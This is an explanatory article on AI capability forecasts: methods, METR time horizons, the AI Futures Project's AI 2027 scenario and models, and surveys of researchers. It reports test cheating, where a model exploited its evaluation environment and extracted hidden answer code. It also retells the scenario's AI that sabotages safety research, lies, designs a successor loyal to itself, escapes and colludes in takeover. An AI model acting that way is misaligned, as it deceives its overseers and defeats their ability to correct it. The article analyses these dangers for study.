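# Forecasts of AI development over the coming decades and the dangers they imply for society

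## How AI forecasts are made and what they predict

An AI forecast is a prediction about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use it, or how it will change the economy and the balance of power. As of late 2026, some researchers expect machines to outdo the best human scientists within a year or so, while others expect gradual change over half a century. Forecasters call a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level of ability a *timeline*, and they usually express it as probabilities over many years, not as one date. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is real, but some of it arises because they use different methods and predict different things.

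### Early forecasts

The idea behind the shortest timelines dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the century ended. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took up the argument in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good based his date on judgment, and Vinge based his only loosely on the growth of computer hardware.

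The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied much more on measurement. In books published in 1999 and 2005, he extrapolated the exponential fall in the price of computation, compared the results with estimates of the brain's processing power, and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, produced a far more careful version in her "biological anchors" report. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She drew her estimates from biology, ranging from the computation one brain performs before adulthood to the total that evolution needed to produce brains. She then weighted these estimates and projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when somebody could afford the training run. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she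 moved it to about 2040. Later modellers kept one of the report's measures, now usually called *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest forecasting method is extrapolation, which means measuring something over time and extending the trend. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the best AI system measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, could finish about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The trend since 2019 implied that this would rise to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, a newer model had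 been measured at roughly 12 hours, and she already thought her guess was much too low. Extrapolation doesn't rely on a theory of why the trend rises, so it cannot show when the rise will stop or what it means for anything that wasn't measured.

Another approach is to ask experts. The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, which ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents give three pairs of year and probability for each milestone, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how much the answers depend on the question's wording. The organisers asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by a fixed year, and the other half by what year it would reach a fixed probability. For automating the job of retail salesperson, the median answer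 in the fixed-year group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by that year or earlier.

A survey's result also depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, their average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the probability given by the geometric mean of their odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. A survey can show what a profession believes and how much its members disagree, but experts who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting it. Some organisers therefore also question superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics.

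A quantitative model breaks the question into parts, puts a number on each and computes a date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how changing those numbers changes the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had assumed that the length of coding task AI can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and changed that to 4. He had also assumed that AI would need to manage three-year tasks, at 80% reliability, before it could replace a company's programmers, and he cut that to one year. His median date for that replacement moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The advantage of a quantitative model is that anyone can see these assumptions and substitute others, but they are still judgments. Kokotajlo changed the three-year requirement because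 one new AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If task length simply doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Finally, forecasters write scenarios, which are detailed histories of a possible future. The most famous is *AI 2027*, published by the same group in 2025. Writing a scenario forces forecasters to say who does what, in which order, and how governments and rivals respond, which exposes gaps in reasoning that a probability curve would hide. However, a scenario is poor evidence that the events it describes are likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true, and vivid detail tends to make readers forget this.

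The four methods also draw on one another. Scenario writers consult models, and modellers calibrate those models on measured trends, so forecasts that give the same year may all be based on one data set.

### Mode, median and condition

Two forecasters with identical beliefs can announce different years if one reports the mode and the other the median. For example, a forecaster might give an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, and spread the other 49% over the following decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year the forecaster thinks equally likely to be too early or too late, is 2030. Scenarios tend to depict something close to a mode, since a story needs specific dates, whereas survey and model results are usually medians. A group's median is the middle respondent's answer, which may be far from what most members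 think.

A forecast's probability also depends on its conditions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A headline that omits this condition makes the forecast a claim about politics as well as technology. If the chance is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance that governments or companies do slow down, the overall probability is 42% plus the chance that a slowdown happens and such AI still arrives in 2027.

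### The milestones

Forecasters attach their dates to different events, and the names sound more alike than the events are.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches people across most cognitive work; each forecaster draws the line differently |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
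| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

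The terms HLMI and full automation of labour come from the AI Impacts survey, while Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher come from the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project defines AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster with a looser definition can predict that AGI will arrive years earlier without being more optimistic about the technology.

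The survey's results for two related milestones are a reason to be cautious about taking these forecasts literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Yet in the published 2023 results, the median date for the jobs milestone is more than sixty years later than the one for tasks. Adamczewski found that the earlier date has had far more publicity.

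The two company-level milestones are included because they mark stages of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this feedback makes each round of progress come faster than the last, the result is an *intelligence explosion* in Good's sense. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion predict only a short gap between Automated Coder and superintelligence, while others may accept the same date for Automated Coder and still put superintelligence decades away.

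### The time horizon

One measurement carries an unusual share of the weight in current forecasts. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the *time horizon* in March 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

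P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

where T is the human time for a task, P the AI's chance of success, β the steepness of the decline, and H the horizon: at T = H the chance is one half. H measures difficulty. It is not the time for which the AI works, which is often several times shorter. Nor is every task at the horizon a coin flip. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was erratic on the rest.

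In the original paper, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 the doubling time has been nearer three or four months. METR's older task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in this update recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted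 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Extrapolating from here takes one formula. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Going from 16 hours, the old suite's ceiling, to 167 hours, a working month, is an increase of about 10.4 times, or 3.4 doublings. AI would get there in about 24 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 14 if each takes four. Starting from 40 hours, a working week, leaves just over two doublings, which would take about seven months at the November pace.

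The doubling time in such a calculation is more reliable than the time horizons. For the version of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and in the November suite most human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

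A tenfold increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cheating can also make individual estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that the estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators scored those runs. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

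The most serious doubt is whether the measure applies to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR itself compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, not someone who knows the project, could do in two hours, and reports that AI does worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

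*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, and estimates time horizons at 80% reliability of about 16 and 9 minutes. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. The ratios probably overstate the shortfall if staff also give AI tasks that no system could finish, an objection Naam addresses, and there are no comparable figures from Anthropic. Even a tenfold gap would amount to thirteen months of progress at a four-month doubling time, if ability at messy work is growing as fast as ability at tidy work. Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly.

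### Ability, deployment and social effect

METR measures what AI systems can do when given a task, not how widely they are used. The spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and institutions, which economists call *diffusion*, depends on cost, trust, law and habit as well as on what the technology can do. Diffusion is sometimes quick. The AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Social effects such as unemployment, economic growth or a shift in military power come later and depend on how people respond.

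Many forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting different links in this chain. One may expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and another may expect economic growth to be barely higher in 2035, and both can be right if firms reorganise slowly. The survey milestones concern what would be feasible, so even a correct date for HLMI would not determine how many people still had jobs that year. The two views do conflict if AI can speed up its own spread, by reorganising firms or designing the robots, and the disagreement is then about mechanisms rather than definitions.

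Forecasters who consider the consequences of AI's abilities stress three dangers most. *Economic disruption* is the loss of jobs, wages or whole industries faster than people and institutions can adjust. *Concentration of control* means a small group gains lasting economic, political or military power that others cannot check. *Loss of human oversight* means people can no longer understand, correct or stop important AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

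## The forecast of superintelligence within a few years

People who expect superintelligence before about 2030 think AI companies will automate their own research first, and that the rest will follow, rather than AI spreading through the economy job by job. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It predicts that programming will be automated first, because a computer can check whether code works, the companies own plenty of code to train on, and faster programming is what they most want. AI would then need *research taste*, the skill of choosing the right experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. A company whose AI had both skills could put hundreds of thousands of fast-thinking copies to work on recursive self-improvement. The supply of talented researchers would no longer limit progress, so AI could go from excellent programmer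 to better than every human expert within months.

The usual objection is that today's AI lacks something essential. Daniel Kokotajlo replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that for ten years critics have named one limit after another and new models have passed them. He takes two possible limits seriously, that AI systems don't keep learning from experience as an employee does and that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. His intuition is that full automation of coding is at most five years away, given how far AI has come in the last five and how fast programming agents improved in 2025. He gives this intuition some weight, but the group's model points to later dates, and where the two conflict he thinks his intuition is probably wrong and mostly follows the model.

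The group also gives some weight to a cruder calculation. In late 2025 the leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about fourfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that this is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom levelled off, but keeps the calculation because AI, unlike railways or smartphones, could in principle do all the work there is.

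### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the result and started over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style, but he disclaims credit for the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

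The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy and unreliable, though useful to firms that supervise them closely. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and in mid-2026 its government starts merging the country's AI laboratories into one national project. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

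In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of research. The safety team finds that, if it escaped, it might be able to hack into servers and keep copies of itself running, and OpenBrain doesn't release it. Chinese spies steal it in February. Agent-3, which programs better than any human, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Its work on algorithms goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments still require scarce computing power and people still have to help choose them. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to increases in computing power, so it estimates that overall progress only doubles. It therefore doesn't expect automated programming alone to cause an intelligence explosion.

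Progress speeds up as the AIs' research taste improves. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, think at fifty times human speed and make a year of algorithmic progress every week. The White House has asked for plans to strike Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at tasks more than honesty, and its goals differ from the ones its makers wrote down. Tests suggest that it is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower takes the evidence to the *New York Times* in October, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the Chinese project is two months behind.

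In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Officials give Agent-5 more and more authority because its advice is excellent and they fear China. By the end of 2028, its factories make a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves only themselves, and in mid-2030 the AI they jointly created kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The danger in this ending is that people voluntarily give up oversight of AI. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that he worries less about AI escaping than about people willingly giving it power without realising that its goals differ from theirs.

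In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers join OpenBrain, establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and shut it down. The company builds replacements that reason in plain English so that people can read their plans. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to transfer rivals' computing power to it, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. By April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that seems to follow its orders, which come from a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

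Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because they have moral scruples and partly because they fear that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them. The committee agrees to let every member read every other member's conversations with the AI, and a majority votes to keep the 2028 election fair. Most people end up rich and healthy, under a world government that the United States controls. This ending is much better than the other, but it still shows the danger of concentrated control, because it depends on the restraint of a few people whom nobody else could have overruled. AI 2027 states that it does not recommend this course.

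Kokotajlo and colleagues were also less certain of the dates than the title *AI 2027* suggests. They regarded the scenario up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because straight-line trends support it. They thought the leap in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own forecasts and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

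### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group published a simulation based on the same argument. It calculates how quickly the inputs to AI research, chiefly computing power and human labour, raise effective compute and therefore AI's abilities. Better AI then adds to the research labour, which speeds up further progress. Each run draws its assumptions at random from ranges a forecaster finds plausible, and the spread of results over many runs gives the probabilities.

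The first stage predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which the forecaster judges a company could do without its programmers. Shortages of chips, money or recruits can slow the trend, while AI's help with research speeds it up. The forecasters also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without that help. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the trend line must eventually become vertical.

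A physicist who commented on the model disagreed, arguing that a working life contains perhaps ten years of actual programming, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and ordinary exponential growth would be enough to reach that level. The required horizon is little more than a guess. Kokotajlo set it at three years and Lifland at about 125. If the horizon keeps doubling every five and a half months, that difference alone accounts for about two and a half years, roughly the gap between their forecasts.

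In the next stage, AI acquires research taste. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

The last stage covers what happens once AI does all the research. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. In some runs, superintelligence follows within months. In others, the acceleration stops and further progress has to wait for more computing power. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

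The AI Futures Project warned that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo thought it the best model of its kind, but he did not trust it very much on dates, and he trusted it even less on the speed of the final stages. Lifland was very uncertain about when the Automated Coder would arrive, giving a 10% chance that it would be by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would be after 2085.

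### How the authors' dates moved

The group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. New evidence about AI played little part. The group's later revisions all brought the dates forward again.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
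|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, in the group's strict sense (top-expert level) | Most likely year 2027; medians 2028 (Kokotajlo) and early 2030s (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2032 (Lifland; early 2032 in the April post) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AGI, same definition | Medians about a year and a half earlier than in December |
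| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo); the group's dates in general slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| 10 November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because both the milestones and the assumptions behind the dates changed. Until August, the authors hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since then, they have assumed that development goes as fast as the technology permits.

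The August revision also changed the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived, and d the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, the wait is

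t = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. On those guesses, reaching the milestone would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put it at about 4, though they may well have overestimated it. With the other two guesses unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029 and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. Kokotajlo was encouraged that extrapolations of uplift, time horizon and revenue all gave him nearly the same answer. However, he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and the authors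 acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecast again, by much more. The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The low assumption that had pushed the dates back in December 2025 now looked mistaken.

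The authors then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, most of them simple.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that technical staff report from AI, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
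| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

Someone who expects short timelines can fairly call several of these forecasts cautious. The extrapolations of taste, reported speed-up and Anthropic's automation leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, yet they still give dates no later than mid-2028.

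But the table contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Much of it comes from Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate of the company's pace, and the authors warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. The February date deserves the least trust. The authors reached it by discarding every run that didn't match the new estimate, which in Kokotajlo's August version would be more than 96% of them. This method is sound if the world really has followed one of those unlikely paths, but if the model misjudges how AI ability turns into faster research, the remaining runs contain the same error. The forecast moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

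The authors investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said that the modelling might contain errors but that these were very unlikely to overturn the result. The whole forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors are asking for one. They think that companies aren't on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for one.

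### Others who expect it soon

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction without going as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, and asks why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. It's a reasonable question, but an outside estimate is better evidence than a company's description of itself, even when the two agree.

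Mowshowitz reports that in November Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Christiano's view carries weight because he had earlier written one of the best-known arguments that AI's final rise would be slow.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025 he argued against the shortest timelines because AI couldn't learn on the job, and guessed that it would do so as well as a person by about 2032. This inability to learn on the job is one of the two limits that Kokotajlo takes seriously. Around the start of 2026 Kokotajlo thought that researchers might mostly overcome it by January 2029 or 2030, while some Anthropic employees were promising a solution within the year. The 2030 forecast is therefore easier to defend than the 2027 one,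 which nearly requires researchers to overcome every remaining obstacle at once, but it would still leave governments very little time.

The heads of the leading laboratories have given similar dates for longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the most specific, writing in February 2025 that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The following month, his company told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave more of a target than a forecast when he said in October 2025 that his company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

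These companies raise money and recruit staff on the promise of transformative AI, so their leaders benefit from predicting early dates, whether or not the predictions are right. The leaders also see models that nobody outside their companies has used. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but considers the prediction unlikely to come true and criticizes the company for not defining it more precisely or naming intermediate milestones.

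In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers it respects expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did, and said so in private as well as in public. Private statements are less likely to be salesmanship, though people who work on a technology all day may still overrate it. The group gave these views only a little weight, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it.

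### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the world could avoid both endings of *AI 2027*. The plan mainly proposes a deal between the major powers that includes a slowdown the United States and China can each verify. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026) as wanting the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The extra years would give researchers time to learn how to control such systems, governments time to make policy, and workers time to adjust.

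Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would continue to build more capable AI, slowly and safely. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, one company absorbs its rivals' computing power and a committee controls the result. Plan A is meant to allow more time for safety without concentrating control in this way.

The November forecast makes the plan more urgent and harder to carry out. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, negotiators have months to arrange a slowdown meant to last a decade, so Lifland and colleagues now propose that the industry pause first and that an international agreement follow. In the slowdown ending of their own scenario, *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause in December 2027, when both countries are already working on ways to verify one. The talks fail because neither side wants to be seen giving in and neither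 trusts the other to comply.

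## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels expect

Large surveys of AI researchers and standing panels of forecasters put human-level AI much later than the AI Futures Project does, mostly around the middle of the century. These dates combine widely differing answers, so they don't show that most respondents expect little to happen before then. The same groups see a real chance that human-level AI will come much sooner.

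### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 it widened the pool to six venues and about 20,000 researchers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

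| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two rounds. The addition of researchers from four more venues doesn't explain the shift, since they held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

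AI Impacts ran another survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) summarizes their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which implies that the expected dates moved earlier again.

The years in the table are often called medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answer. The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers is a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives to HLMI by year t, the forecast of all N respondents is the average

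F(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)]

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If half of a group were sure of 2030 and the other half sure of 2100, the averaged curve would stay at 50% for seventy years, and any year in between could serve as the group's date although nobody believed in it. Real answers are less extreme, but they do vary a great deal. The uncertainty band around the average narrowed in 2023 only because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

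The researchers' averaged forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027, about four years after the survey, which the 2047 date alone does not show.

Predictions for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date became earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. This is partly because a task that people expect in five years can't move thirteen years earlier. Oddly, though, 15 of the 18 tasks carried over from 2016 had later dates in the newer rounds, while the expected date for AI to do every task had become earlier.

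Respondents were also split on what would follow HLMI. One question asked about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research. The median respondent gave this argument a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median estimate for AI becoming vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder, which is a much less demanding starting point than HLMI. The typical researcher in the survey therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project about both when the last stage begins and how fast it goes.

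### Tasks and jobs

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Slow adoption by employers and customers' preference for people therefore can't explain why respondents expect jobs to outlast the tasks they consist of.

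Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents estimated when all jobs would be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated and give a date for that too. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may well lead respondents to give a later final date. The HLMI question's "every task" is more abstract, and respondents may picture a very capable machine without considering the hard cases. They may also not regard an occupation as the sum of its tasks.

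The survey also contains a third, indirect estimate. Respondents estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This somewhat supports the earlier date, though researchers may find it easier to picture human-level performance in one field than in all of them.

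Like the date for retail salespeople, the date for HLMI depends on the wording of the question. The forecast was 2040 among respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, and 2057 among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Even 2057 is earlier than the combined forecast from the 2022 survey, so the shift towards shorter timelines appears with either wording.

Adamczewski therefore recommends pooling the answers about tasks and jobs and reporting a range. In his reanalysis, the researchers gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents their answers more fairly than the single year 2047. But pooling still averages inconsistent answers, and nobody knows which answer respondents would keep if they had to reconcile the two.

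### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, started a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the same computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, so they are a very different group from the authors AI Impacts surveys.

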